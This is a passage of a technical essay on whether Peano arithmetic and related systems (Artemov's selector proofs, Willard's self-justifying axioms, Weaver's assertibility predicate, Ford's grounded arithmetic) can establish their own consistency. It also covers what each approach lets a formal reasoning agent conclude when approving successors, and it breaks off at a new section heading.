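Explicit reflection is the principle that, for each number n, PA proves the implication Proof_PA(n, ⌜P⌝) → P. If n codes a proof of P, then PA proves P and therefore the implication. If n does not, PA can refute the left side by computation, which also proves the implication. Gödel suggested the principle in a 1938 lecture, published only in 1995, and Artemov and Tyko Strassen found it independently in 1992. Given a selector proof, substituting the numeral for n in the verifier's conclusion yields the theorem Proof_PA(s(n), ⌜Fₙ⌝), and explicit reflection then gives Fₙ.

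The explicit function s matters because if PA proved only ∀x □Fₓ, we would need to assume that PA is 1-consistent to conclude that it proves each Fₙ. With the selector s, we can compute s(n) and inspect it.

### The selector proof for PA

The natural argument that PA is consistent is that its axioms are true, its rules lead from truths to truths, and 0=1 is false. PA cannot carry out this argument for all its formulas at once, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of arithmetic defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic. But PA can define truth up to any given level of complexity, which logicians measure by how often a formula alternates between "there is" and "for all". For each n there is a formula Trₙ, a partial truth predicate, such that PA proves

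Trₙ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of complexity up to n. (For formulas with free variables, Trₙ also takes a list of values for them.) Logicians had these predicates by the 1950s.

Artemov (2020), in *The Provability of Consistency*, uses them to build a selector. Given a number d, it works as follows.

1. If d does not code a derivation in PA, a computation shows this, and the record of the computation becomes a proof of C(d).
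2. If d does code a derivation, find an n large enough that Trₙ covers every formula in it.
3. For each axiom A in the derivation, construct a proof in PA of Trₙ(⌜A⌝).
4. Go through the remaining lines in order and construct a proof that Trₙ holds of each, using the fact that the rules of inference preserve Trₙ. For example, if Trₙ holds of φ and of φ → ψ, it holds of ψ.
5. Add a proof of ¬Trₙ(⌜0=1⌝), which PA has because it refutes 0=1.
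6. Conclude that 0=1 is not a line of the derivation, and hence C(d).

The code of the assembled proof is s(d). Every loop in the procedure has a bound that one can calculate from d, so s is primitive recursive. The explanation of why it always succeeds uses only facts about finite lists of symbols, which PA can prove. PA therefore proves

∀x Proof_PA(s(x), ⌜C(x)⌝).

Con(PA) is this sentence without the proof predicate around C(x). PA cannot remove the predicate because the procedure has no single truth predicate that works for every d. More complex derivations need a larger n, and the proofs about Trₙ then use induction for more complex formulas. If PA could prove that one formula holds of everything provable and fails for 0=1, it would prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem rules out such a formula but still allows a separate one for each derivation.

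The third step relies on the axioms of the derivation d, because PA uses an axiom A to prove that Trₙ holds of A. This is plainer in the 2024 paper's version, which joins all the formulas of the derivation into one conjunction and proves it by repeating the derivation. So s(d) relies on the same axioms as d. If d were a proof of a contradiction, s(d) would use contradictory axioms to prove that d is not such a proof. The argument is still valid, but this limits whom it could persuade.

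The sentence that PA proves also holds for non-standard elements. In a model where a non-standard element a codes a "proof" of 0=1, the element s(a) codes a "proof" that a does not code a proof of 0=1. Artemov regards this as a harmless accident, because the selector s returns an ordinary proof for every ordinary n.

### How far the method goes

Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it selects use only axioms from one finite part of PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that the series F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof in PA exactly when PA proves ∀x F(x).

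In one direction, a proof of ∀x F(x) is finite, so it uses a finite set of axioms, and each F(n) follows from those axioms by adding one more step to the proof. In the other direction, for each finite part W of its axioms, PA proves that for any number x, if W proves F(x), then F(x) holds. If PA also proves that W proves every F(x), it can conclude ∀x F(x). The logician Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem prohibits, and Artemov takes this to show that it prohibits the compact ones.

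Non-compact proofs also have a limit. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out that PA has no selector proof of the consistency series for PA + Con(PA).

1. A proof of 0=1 from PA + Con(PA) can easily be turned into a proof in PA of □(0=1), which is the negation of Con(PA). So PA would prove that, for every x, it can prove "x does not code a proof of □(0=1)".
2. Now reason in PA and suppose □□(0=1). Then some x codes a proof of □(0=1). This is a checkable fact about x, so PA can prove it.
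3. By steps 1 and 2, PA proves both that x codes such a proof and that it does not. Hence □(0=1).
4. So PA proves □□(0=1) → □(0=1), and by Löb's theorem it proves □(0=1). But PA is sound, and □(0=1) is false.

Each sentence "n does not code a proof of □(0=1)" is nevertheless true and checkable, so PA proves it. The argument therefore gives a series that has no selector proof in PA, even though PA proves each of its members.

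Gadsby's criterion for checkable formulas explains the limit. He allows the selector to be any computable function that the theory proves total. If a computation can decide F(x) for each number, then PA has a selector proof of the series exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

To see why the implication is enough, take any x. If F(x) is true, PA proves it by computation. If F(x) is false, then by the implication PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(x). In both cases PA proves F(x), and this reasoning can be formalized in PA. Conversely, if PA is consistent and proves every F(x), no F(x) can be false, because PA would then refute it as well.

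For consistency, the criterion is that PA has a selector proof of the consistency series for a theory W exactly when PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is W. Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. The condition fails when W is PA + Con(PA), because otherwise PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. When W is PA, the condition holds because PA trivially proves "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". That proof needs no truth predicates, and its triviality suggests that the existence of a selector proof is weak evidence of anything about PA.

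PA has selector proofs of the consistency of some theories between PA and PA + Con(PA). One such theory adds to PA a weakened consistency statement, called slow consistency, which PA still cannot prove in the ordinary way. PA also has selector proofs that every hydra loses all its heads, and of the Goodstein and Paris–Harrington theorems, two other well-known truths that it cannot prove in the ordinary way. Gadsby shows that any series provable with two nested selectors is provable with one, so a selector proof that selector proofs exist yields nothing further.

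Grobner extends the result about consistency from PA to every theory that has machine-recognisable axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Each of these theories has a selector proof of its own consistency series. He concludes that Gödel's theorem separates two kinds of uniformity, because a theory can have one algorithm that proves every instance, and can verify that algorithm, without having a proof of the single sentence covering them all.

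### Whether Con(PA) misstates consistency

In March 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck and others on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list discussed the first version of Artemov's paper. Timothy Chow doubted that the idea was new. He pointed out in *Forward* (Chow 2019) that logicians already knew that ZF proves that any finite set of its axioms has a model, and that they knew similar results for large parts of PA.

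Artemov's later answer concerns Mostowski's theorem that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Its proof contains a selector, but the theorem itself, formalised with □, states only that these consistency proofs exist. Deriving the consistency of each part from that would require □P → P. The difference is narrow because, as Gadsby notes, whenever PA proves ∀x □F(x), one can obtain a selector by searching for the first proof of each F(x).

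Heck (2019), in *Forward*, objects that whether a formal sentence adequately expresses an informal statement depends on the sentence's intended interpretation, which for PA is the standard model. Under that interpretation, Con(PA) is true if and only if PA is consistent. Non-standard models help explain why PA does not prove Con(PA), but they do not affect its meaning. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, also has a formal version that begins with "for all x", and nobody thinks this version is about infinitely large numbers. Heck asks whether Artemov would also say that the formal version of the Paris–Harrington theorem misstates that theorem, since it too is true but fails in some models of PA.

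Given Gadsby's later result, if a selector proof of the consistency series shows that PA proves its consistency, then by the same standard PA proves the Paris–Harrington theorem, read as a series with one statement for each value of a parameter. Artemov could accept this, but logicians would then have to redescribe the best-known examples of what PA cannot prove, and consistency would no longer be a special case.

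Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, tries to settle the matter inside PA by proving that the consistency of PA is equivalent to its consistency series. He formalises "every member of the series is true" with the partial truth predicate Tr₁ and one quantifier over all members. He then formalises consistency as ∀x C(x), which is Con(PA), and shows that PA proves the two formalisations equivalent. So the single sentence that expresses the truth of the whole series in PA is equivalent to the one Artemov considers too strong. The series is weaker only when its members are taken one at a time. Heck has the better argument about what Con(PA) means.

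### A selector that also works for inconsistent theories

Grobner's proof uses a simpler selector than Artemov's. Given a number x, the selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0=1. If not, it returns the record of that check as a proof of C(x). If so, it adds a derivation of C(x) from 0=1 to that proof. Weaver's result on reflective coherence uses the same case split, which does not rely on the assumption that the theory is consistent.

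Heck had used the same case split against Artemov in an April 2019 post, which *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov 2019) quotes in full. Heck calls a theory T "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1 in T. The weak theory IΣ₁ can prove that every T containing Robinson arithmetic is Artemov consistent, even PA with 0=1 added as an axiom. Heck compares the notion to Rosser's version of consistency, which many theories can also prove of themselves and which some inconsistent theories satisfy.

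Artemov replied the next day that Heck had misunderstood him. The first version of his paper had discussed this notion only to contrast it with his own proposal. Two days later, in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) answered that the proof in the paper was an informal proof of that notion, and that one could formalise it as such. Artemov partly concedes this in the 2020 version of the paper, where he derives the sentence ∀x □C(x) as a by-product of his proof.

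The same version describes the case-split selector and rejects it. Artemov requires a consistency proof to include a contentual proof, Hilbert's term for reasoning with meaningful statements rather than strings of symbols, and a formalisation in PA, which certifies that the contentual proof used no assumptions from outside PA. The case-split selector meets only the second requirement, because it shows only that one could produce a formal proof of C(x) even if C(x) were false. The argument with truth predicates, however, gives a reason why no derivation contains 0=1. Artemov admits that distinguishing these arguments takes informal judgement, but replies that logicians also use such judgement when they prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's formula.

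The comparison with Rosser is only partly apt. The difference between Rosser's formula and Con(PA) can be stated exactly, because his version of □ does not satisfy the derivability conditions. No similar condition separates the two selectors. Both are primitive recursive, and PA proves that both return proofs of the same sentences.

The selector with truth predicates also works for inconsistent theories. The 2024 paper gives a version for every arithmetical theory that contains PA, and the construction goes through even for PA with the axiom 0=1. In the third step the theory has to prove that Trₙ holds of 0=1, and it can do so from the axiom 0=1. The contentual part excludes this theory, because nobody accepts 0=1 as a premise. All the assurance therefore comes from accepting the axioms, and someone who accepts the axioms of PA as true already has a reason to believe PA consistent. Artemov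 makes a similar point when he writes that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

The gain Artemov sees in selector proofs is that the set of assumptions one has to trust stays the same, instead of growing with each stronger theory used to prove the last one consistent. Suppose PA proves that a control program never opens the valve under pressure. To conclude that the program is safe on each input, one needs PA to be consistent, and Artemov argues that PA can now supply this assumption. This suits someone who trusts PA, but someone who doubts it has no more reason to believe its selector proof than its theorem about the valve.

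### The step from provability to truth

In September 2025 Artemov gave a talk, *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*, at the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow. The accompanying discussion slides are on Math-Net.Ru, where the seminar's page lists no author for them. The slides accept that Artemov's selector and verifier exist, address whether they amount to a proof of consistency in PA, and give two ways to understand that claim.

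On one reading, the verifier is an ordinary PA proof of a different statement, that for each n the number s(n) codes a proof of C(n). Inferring from this that n does not code a proof of 0=1 requires the assumption that what PA proves is true, which PA does not contain. On the other reading, consistency is a series of statements, and a selector proof is a new kind of proof for a new kind of statement. The slides call this a possible position, but the resulting system is PA with additional means of expression and proof, and calling it PA is misleading. The slides also question why selectors must be primitive recursive, when other classes of computable functions would serve as well.

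Artemov replies to the objection that selector proofs enlarge PA by noting that they add no theorems, since explicit reflection turns them into ordinary proofs of each member of the series. He also distinguishes them from a rule Joseph Shoenfield studied in 1959, which lets one infer ∀x F(x) from a computable list of proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. PA would prove Con(PA) with that rule, but a selector proof does not prove ∀x F(x). Artemov adds that some true general statements remain unprovable even as a series, because PA must verify the selector and cannot do so for the consistency of PA + Con(PA).

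These replies meet the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Explicit reflection takes PA from "s(n) codes a proof of C(n)" to C(n) for any particular n. But PA never needed a selector for that, because it can prove each C(n) by direct computation. The selector proof was supposed to add generality. To keep the generality and drop the reference to proofs, PA would need

∀x (Proof_PA(s(x), ⌜C(x)⌝) → C(x)),

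and together with the verifier this would give Con(PA). So the general statement that PA proves is about which proofs exist, and what it proves about consistency itself it proves case by case. Someone outside PA who trusts it can take the last step for all n at once. A reasoner confined to PA cannot.

### An agent that has not seen the proof

The machine M is confined in this way if it reasons only in PA. For each numeral n, it can prove "if n codes a proof of P, then P". But by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove "if some x codes a proof of P, then P" unless it can prove P. So whether Artemov's distinction helps M depends on whether its successor gives it a specific proof of P or only the claim that one exists.

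If the successor hands over a proof, M has a particular number n. To derive P by explicit reflection, M must first establish that n codes a proof of P by checking the proof line by line, which it could already do.

If the successor reports only that it has found a proof, M knows □P but has no specific numeral for the proof. As Gadsby records, PA can prove that for every x the implication "if x codes a proof of P, then P" is provable. M can use this to reason that some x codes the successor's proof, that PA can prove that it does, and that PA can therefore prove P. But this conclusion is just □P, which M already knew.

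The designers could instead change M's licence, as Weaver suggested for other cases. They could let M act on a selector proof of a series F(0), F(1), F(2), … whenever a proof of ∀x F(x) would permit the action. This covers the case that Weaver's own change left out, in which M can prove that every instance has a proof but cannot prove the general claim. Using a primitive recursive selector also requires less of the theory than relying on a bare claim that proofs exist. If the instances are checkable, the theory need only be consistent, because a consistent theory with such a selector proof proves every F(n), and a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves no false checkable sentence.

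But M learns nothing new about its axioms this way. By Gadsby's criterion, PA has selector proofs for the same general claims about checkable properties that PA + Con(PA) proves. Designers who let M act on all such proofs have in effect given it Con(PA) as an assumption, which they had to justify themselves.

M could also use the new licence to approve a successor in advance. This requires a selector proof of the series "if n codes a proof that action b meets the goal, then b meets the goal", which M has. The selector checks whether n codes such a proof and, if so, returns that proof with one step added. A successor with inconsistent axioms would pass in the same way if M shared those axioms. Artemov's requirement of a contentual proof is meant to exclude such selectors, but a machine that accepts whatever its proof checker accepts cannot apply that requirement.

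If the goal is that the cooling routine eventually finishes, consistency is not enough for selector proofs, just as it is not enough for ordinary ones. M would need a guarantee that PA never proves that a search finishes when it runs for ever. One such mistake would be for PA to prove its own inconsistency. By the argument of Kurahashi and Sinclaire, PA has no selector proof even that it never does this.

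If M knows that the successor's proofs have at most m symbols, it can accept the successor's report without seeing the proof. Such a proof uses only axioms of at most m symbols, and there are finitely many of these, apart from the choice of names for variables. For any finite set of its axioms, PA can prove that if those axioms prove P, then P.

The earlier way of using such a limit required going through every number up to an enormous bound. A 1986 result of Pavel Pudlák, which Grobner relates to selector proofs, gives a much shorter way. PA can prove that none of its proofs of at most m symbols leads to a contradiction, and the length of this proof grows only polynomially with m, whereas the number of possible proofs grows exponentially. Applying the result to PA with ¬P as an extra axiom gives a proof of similar length that if P has a proof of at most m symbols, then P. This is an ordinary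 proof of a single sentence, so it needs neither a new licence nor a new definition of consistency. But if the successor may extend its own memory, or build further machines without a limit fixed beforehand, M again has to reason about proofs of every length.

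## The view that a differently built logic can affirm its own consistency

Artemov keeps PA and changes what counts as a proof of its consistency, while other logicians have kept a single consistency sentence and changed the theory. Gödel's second theorem requires a formula □ that satisfies D1 to D3, enough arithmetic to prove those conditions, and a logic that permits the steps from them to a contradiction. A theory that lacks one of these may be able to prove its own consistency sentence.

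The formula that expresses consistency is the easiest part to change, but changing it gains little. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that D1 and D2 alone do not rule out a theory that proves a version of its own consistency. PA can prove its consistency in Rosser's sense, for example, but this means little. PA has a proof that 0 and 1 are different, so only a number smaller than that proof's code could code a Rosser proof of 0=1, and PA can check these finitely many candidates one by one. The more serious proposals weaken the arithmetic, add a new predicate, or give up part of classical logic.

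### Consistency as an axiom

A theory can prove its own consistency in one line if its consistency is an axiom. For a theory T and a method of proof d, the diagonal lemma lets us write an axiom that amounts to "method d gives no proof of 0=1 from T together with this axiom". The logician Stephen Kleene discussed such axioms, which usually make the theory inconsistent. If T is PA and d is ordinary proof, Gödel's second theorem applies to the enlarged theory, which is therefore inconsistent because it proves its own consistency.

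In *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, Dan Willard (2013) calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He obtains such theories by limiting both their arithmetic and their method of proof.

His theories have symbols for addition and doubling, and for several functions whose value never exceeds their largest input, such as subtraction and division. They have no symbol for multiplication, but they can express it as a relation. For nonzero x and y, z is their product when z divided by x, rounded down, is y, and z−1 divided by x is less than y. The theories can therefore prove that if z is the product of x and y, it is also the product of y and x. They do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product.

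To prove a theorem by semantic tableau, one assumes that it is false and breaks this assumption and the axioms into simpler parts, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. A tableau proof cannot simply cite a lemma, because the method lacks modus ponens, the rule that derives Q from P and P → Q. The method proves the same theorems as ordinary logic, but the proofs can be enormously longer. Willard also allows a faster version, Tab-1, in which a proof may cite lemmas of the simplest kinds, namely that all numbers have some checkable property or that some number has one.

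Given a base theory A, such as PA, his system has four groups of axioms:

- definitions of 0, 1, addition and doubling, which make it possible to name any number n with a number of symbols proportional to the length of n in binary;
- a finite set of axioms that proves every true sentence that a bounded computation can check;
- for each universal sentence Φ with checkable instances, the axiom "if some number codes a proof of Φ in A, then Φ";
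- the self-referential axiom that no tableau or Tab-1 proofs from all these axioms, including this one, lead to both a universal sentence of this kind and its negation.

Willard proved that the system is consistent if all the axioms of A are true in the standard model. The system's axioms are easy to write down, but this result is hard to prove. With PA as the base theory, the third group lets the system prove every universal sentence with checkable instances that PA proves. Taking 0=1 for Φ also makes PA's consistency an axiom. The system therefore assumes that PA is reliable, and only the step to its own consistency uses self-reference.

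The third group contains infinitely many axioms. Willard can replace them with a single axiom, but the system then proves a translation of each Φ. PA can show that this translation is equivalent to Φ, though the weaker system perhaps cannot. He suggests that an engineer could add several such axioms, chosen to suit the application.

### Why multiplication has to go

Willard explains the limits of his method by how fast numbers grow. Starting from 2, a hundred doublings give a number with 102 binary digits, while a hundred squarings give one with more than 10³⁰. A theory that proves multiplication total has a short proof that the second number exists, which allows Gödel's diagonal argument to work even for tableau proofs. Willard strengthened earlier results by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski, showing that most theories in which multiplication is total cannot prove their own tableau consistency.

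Better methods of proof have the same effect. Let hᵢ be the function that multiplies a number by 2^(2^i). Applying hᵢ twice is the same as applying hᵢ₊₁ once, so a proof that hᵢ always has a value can be extended to hᵢ₊₁ in a fixed number of steps. A proof that cites each of these lemmas in turn needs only about n steps to show that 2^(2^n) exists. The lemmas have the form "for every v there is a w", which Tab-2 proofs may cite and Tab-1 proofs may not. Willard showed that a theory in which addition is total cannot prove its own consistency for Tab-2.

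Ordinary proofs may cite any lemma. For these proofs, work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others implies that no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor. Willard has systems that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, but they omit the axiom that every number has a successor. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) treats the inability to cite lemmas as a real loss. It argues that a method of proof does not capture the purpose of most logics without some rule for citing lemmas, and shows that a self-justifying system can support a restricted rule of this kind.

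### A copy that the machine cannot trust

A machine M that reasoned in Willard's system could still work with ordinary programs. If PA proves that the control program never opens the valve under pressure, the system built on PA proves it too. Willard also shows that the system can prove rounded floating-point multiplication total, as well as a multiplication that returns the two halves of a product as separate numbers. Both are close to what computers do. However, the third group of axioms does not carry over PA's theorems of the form "for every input there is a completed run", such as the claim that a cooling routine finishes from every starting state. M would have to prove these with its own weak arithmetic.

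The consistency axiom is less useful to M than it appears. Suppose an assistant using the same system reports a proof of Φ. To act on the report, M needs □Φ → Φ, where □ now stands for provability by the system's own method. A short argument shows that the system cannot prove this for every universal sentence with checkable instances. Let G be a sentence of this kind that the system proves equivalent to ¬□G.

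1. Suppose the system proves □G → G. Then it proves □G → ¬□G, and hence ¬□G.
2. From ¬□G and the equivalence, it proves G.
3. The proof of G is an actual proof, which the system can check, so it also proves □G. This contradicts step 1.

The argument uses D1 but neither D2 nor D3, so weakening the arithmetic does not avoid it. Consistency ordinarily guarantees that universal theorems of this kind are true, but Willard's system cannot prove that this holds for itself, because it would then prove □G → G.

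M does have the corresponding axioms for the base theory, so it can act on a safety proof from an assistant that reasons in PA. It has no such general justification for acting on a safety proof from an assistant that reasons as M does.

### A predicate for what one may assert

Weaver keeps all of PA. His response to the four failures of trust that he describes is to add a predicate W, where W(P) means that P is assertible, or in other words that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting P. It does not mean that P has a proof in some particular formal system. The predicate has these axioms:

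1. W(A ∨ B) ↔ W(A) ∨ W(B)
2. W(A ∧ B) ↔ W(A) ∧ W(B)
3. ∃n W(A(n)) → W(∃n A(n))
4. W(∀n A(n)) ↔ ∀n W(A(n))
5. W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B))
6. A → W(A)

Weaver calls axiom 6, A → W(A), capture. He justifies it by requiring that anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, so they can easily turn a proof of A into a proof that A is assertible. The converse, W(A) → A, which he calls release, is not an axiom. Accepting release would mean vouching for all justifications at once, including those that rely on release, which Weaver regards as circular.

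W applies to sentences that themselves contain W, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬W(L), a version of the liar sentence. If L holds, the equivalence gives ¬W(L) and capture gives W(L), so the system proves ¬L. If the system also had release, W(L) would imply L, which contradicts ¬L, so the system would prove ¬W(L). But ¬W(L) is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent.

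Classical logic causes a problem even without release. Since L is equivalent to ¬W(L), the theorem ¬L is equivalent to ¬¬W(L). Classical logic lets us cancel the double negation to get W(L). Capture applied to ¬L gives W(¬L), and by axiom 5 the two together give W(0=1), so the system would prove that a contradiction is assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic, which has no general law that P or not-P holds and no general rule for cancelling double negations. He keeps the classical laws for sentences without W, so M can still use every theorem of PA.

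Even so, the same steps lead to ¬¬W(0=1). The system cannot prove that 0=1 is assertible, but it refutes the claim that 0=1 is not assertible, so it cannot limit what its own assertibility predicate applies to.

### How the system endorses its theorems

Let S be a theory that extends PA. Weaver's enlarged theory, here S⁺, has the axioms of S, induction and the laws of logic for the larger language, the six axioms for W, and one further axiom, which he calls the jump axiom and which states that every axiom on this list is assertible. Let □ stand for provability in S⁺. Weaver shows that S⁺ proves ∀g (□g → W(g)), which means that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible. The proof goes line by line through an arbitrary derivation in S⁺.

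1. By the jump axiom, every axiom on the list is assertible.
2. The jump axiom does not cover itself, but it is an axiom, so capture applies to it and makes it assertible as well.
3. The only rule of inference is modus ponens under universal quantifiers, which leads from ∀n A(n) and ∀n (A(n) → B(n)) to ∀n B(n). If the first two are assertible, then by axiom 4 so are A(n) and A(n) → B(n) for each n. By axiom 5, B(n) is assertible for each n, and by axiom 4 so is ∀n B(n).
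4. By induction on the length of the derivation, every line is assertible.

The usual argument that PA is consistent has the same form, but PA has no truth predicate general enough to carry it out. In S⁺ the new predicate takes the place of truth, and because S⁺ lacks release, the liar sentence does not cause a contradiction.

Let C(g) be the formula "g does not code a proof of 0=1 in S⁺". S⁺ proves, by Weaver's case split, that every C(g) is provable. It then proves that every C(g) is assertible, by the theorem above, and that ∀g C(g) is assertible, by axiom 4. Since ∀g C(g) is Con(S⁺), S⁺ proves W(Con(S⁺)), the sentence that its consistency is assertible. It does not prove Con(S⁺) unless it is inconsistent, because Gödel's theorem applies to it as an extension of PA. S⁺ lacks release, so it cannot infer Con(S⁺) from W(Con(S⁺)).

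Weaver shows that if S is sound, S⁺ does not prove falsehoods assertible. If it did, the endorsement would be worthless. He assigns false sentences to levels, and a sentence that is false at one level stays false at all later ones. A false equation is false from level 0. W(P) is false at a level if P is false at the level before, so no sentence W(P) is false at level 0. A → B is false at a level if, at that level or an earlier one, B is false and A is not. The other connectives and the quantifiers work as usual.

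Capture is never false under this definition, because W(A) becomes false only after A does. Release can be false, because at level 0 the sentence 0=1 is false but W(0=1) is not yet false. Weaver checks that no axiom of S⁺ is false at any level and that modus ponens preserves this property. If P is a false arithmetical sentence, then P is false at level 0, W(P) at level 1, W(W(P)) at level 2, and so on, so none of these sentences is a theorem of S⁺.

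The guarantee depends on the soundness of S, which the designers have to establish for themselves. Consistency is not enough. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), then S⁺ proves that 0=1 is provable and therefore, by its own theorem, that 0=1 is assertible. Any model of S also becomes a model of S⁺ if W holds of every sentence, so the axioms do not require W to distinguish good justifications from bad ones.

### Acting on what is assertible

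S⁺ proves W(P) where M might need P, so Weaver also changes what permits M to act. Under his box rule, if P permits an action, W(P) also permits it. When an assistant that uses S⁺ reports a proof of P, M knows □P, derives W(P) and may act. If M has proved that every A(n) is provable, it derives W(A(n)) for every n and then W(∀n A(n)). If it has proved P ∨ □P, it derives P ∨ W(P), then W(P) ∨ W(P) by capture, and so W(P). The simpler rule, which let M act on □P, did not cover these last two cases.

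The rule does not permit too much, at least for arithmetical conditions. Unlike the licence that ignores every mention of provability, it does not let M act on "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", because provability implies assertibility but not the reverse, and no axiom leads from W(A) → W(B) to W(A → B). More generally, if S is sound, Weaver's result on levels implies that an arithmetical sentence P is true whenever M proves W(P). The designers can make this argument, but M cannot, because it cannot prove that assertible sentences are true. It acts on them because its licence allows it to.

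Approving a successor that will itself act is harder, because M has to establish in advance that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. Weaver solves this by letting each agent in the series accept a slightly weaker conclusion than the next one does. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with an axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Agent i may take an action if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible with κᵢ nested uses of W. If the successor needs κ₂ uses to act, its parent can prove that the successor's conclusions are assertible. This adds one more use, giving the κ₁ uses that the parent needs to act.

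No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms, because a sequence of ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever. But any finite set of the axioms can be satisfied, so by compactness the whole set is consistent. In its models, the constants name non-standard numbers. A single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, so one can read κ₁ in that proof as some large ordinary number. Weaver thinks a solution with no non-standard element is unlikely unless the problem changes.

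### Statements without a value

Gödel's second theorem still holds for arithmetic with intuitionistic logic, which gives up the law that P or not-P holds. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) derives versions of the theorem from a few conditions on provability and refutability, using a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. In *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction*, Bryan Ford (2024) instead gives up the right to assume a sentence and refute it by deriving a contradiction.

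Ford wanted a logic in which one can define anything by recursion, as in ordinary programming, even a sentence L defined as ¬L. Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, apply the idea to arithmetic. They treat a definition as a program, and a term whose computation never ends has no value. Many rules of inference then apply to a term or sentence only once one has proved that it has a value, which means proving a = a for a number term a and P ∨ ¬P for a sentence P. Proving that L has a value would first require a proof that L has a value, so L leads to no contradiction.

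Double negations cancel in this system, unlike in intuitionistic logic. But P → Q abbreviates ¬P ∨ Q, so even P → P, which means ¬P ∨ P, is not a general law. The change also blocks the usual proof of the second theorem, which relies on D3, □P → □□P. Here D3 means that □P is false or □□P is true, and the system cannot assert either if it cannot show that the search for a proof of P has a definite outcome.

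Bobrow and colleagues wrote more than 35,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle to check the properties of a small version of the system. This version is consistent, can express every computation, and proves that a program returns a given value exactly when it does. It is also complete in the sense that it proves every true sentence, where a sentence counts as true only if a terminating computation gives it the value "true". This does not contradict Gödel's first theorem, because a sentence whose computation runs for ever is neither true nor false in this system.

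This approach suits reasoning about programs. In PA or a standard proof assistant, one usually has to prove that a recursive program terminates before using its definition in a proof. Here one can write the definition first and prove termination later, or never, for programs that should run indefinitely. The 2025 paper gives the example of an embedded system whose scheduler and processes keep calling one another across separate modules. However, M may not argue by cases about whether a program halts until it has shown that the question has an answer. The system also has only two types, numbers and truth values, and a proof assistant for practical use was unfinished.

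### Consistency in grounded arithmetic

Ford (2026), in *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, reports that the successor system, reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA), proves that addition and multiplication are total, so it does not rely on the restriction that Willard needs. Ford also shows that whenever RGA proves a function total, the function does return a value on every input. M could therefore rely on a proof in RGA that its cooling routine finishes from every starting state.

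RGA gives "for all" a new meaning. A universal sentence is true if RGA's own proof search finds a proof for an unspecified number, and false if RGA refutes it for some particular number. Ford proves that some universal sentences have no truth value even though RGA proves every instance of them. So for a consistency sentence that begins with "for all x" to be true, there must be no proof of 0=1, and RGA must also have a general proof that there is none. Artemov objects that Con(PA) expresses more than consistency, and in RGA this is true by definition.

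RGA can define a truth predicate for its whole language, which no consistent classical theory containing arithmetic can do. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) shows, with a machine-checked proof, that whenever RGA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true, and the consistency of RGA follows. This result covers RGA's theorems one at a time. Artemov reports that in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (November 2026), Ford adds another rule of inference, called adoption, to derive a single universal consistency sentence. The resulting system, RGA⁺, is strictly stronger than RGA. Artemov likens adoption to Shoenfield's rule, since both add theorems and selector proofs do not.

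How much the derived sentence helps an agent depends on which system the sentence is about. If it is about RGA, a stronger system proves the consistency of a weaker one, as PA + Con(PA) does for PA. An agent that uses the adoption rule would need a sentence about RGA⁺.

Neither sentence would give the agent what it needs to approve a successor. If □ is provability in the agent's own system, □P → P means ¬□P ∨ P. Let G be defined as ¬□G. Both halves of ¬□G ∨ G are then equivalent to G, so a proof of □G → G would yield a proof of G. The system could check that proof and conclude □G, which contradicts G. A consistent grounded arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own soundness schema either. Since RGA is sound, the designers could still let M act whenever it proves □P, as they could if it used PA. That rule would let M act on the assistant's report, but it wouldn't let M approve a successor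 that hasn't yet produced its proofs.

Ford (2026), in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*, also studies restoring part of what grounded arithmetic gave up. RGA cannot certify that its own unbounded searches have a yes-or-no answer. Ford allows this by adding a single rule that a universal sentence certainly has a value if every numerical instance of it does. In the resulting system, M could argue by cases about whether a program halts on every input, without knowing which case holds. The Gödel sentence then has a value, but the system can neither prove nor refute it. Ford shows that one can consistently add any finite number of true sentences of this kind as axioms.

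## The view that a reasoner can trust its successors conditionally

Weaver's descending constants let an agent approve a successor because each agent claims slightly less about an action than the next one does. The same idea works in classical logic, without a new predicate. By Löb's theorem, an agent that shares a theory with its successor cannot prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But it may be able to prove this under a condition, provided it cannot prove that the condition always holds. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two constructions of this kind in 2013, and Fallenstein and others have since revised them.

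### An infinite chain without conditions

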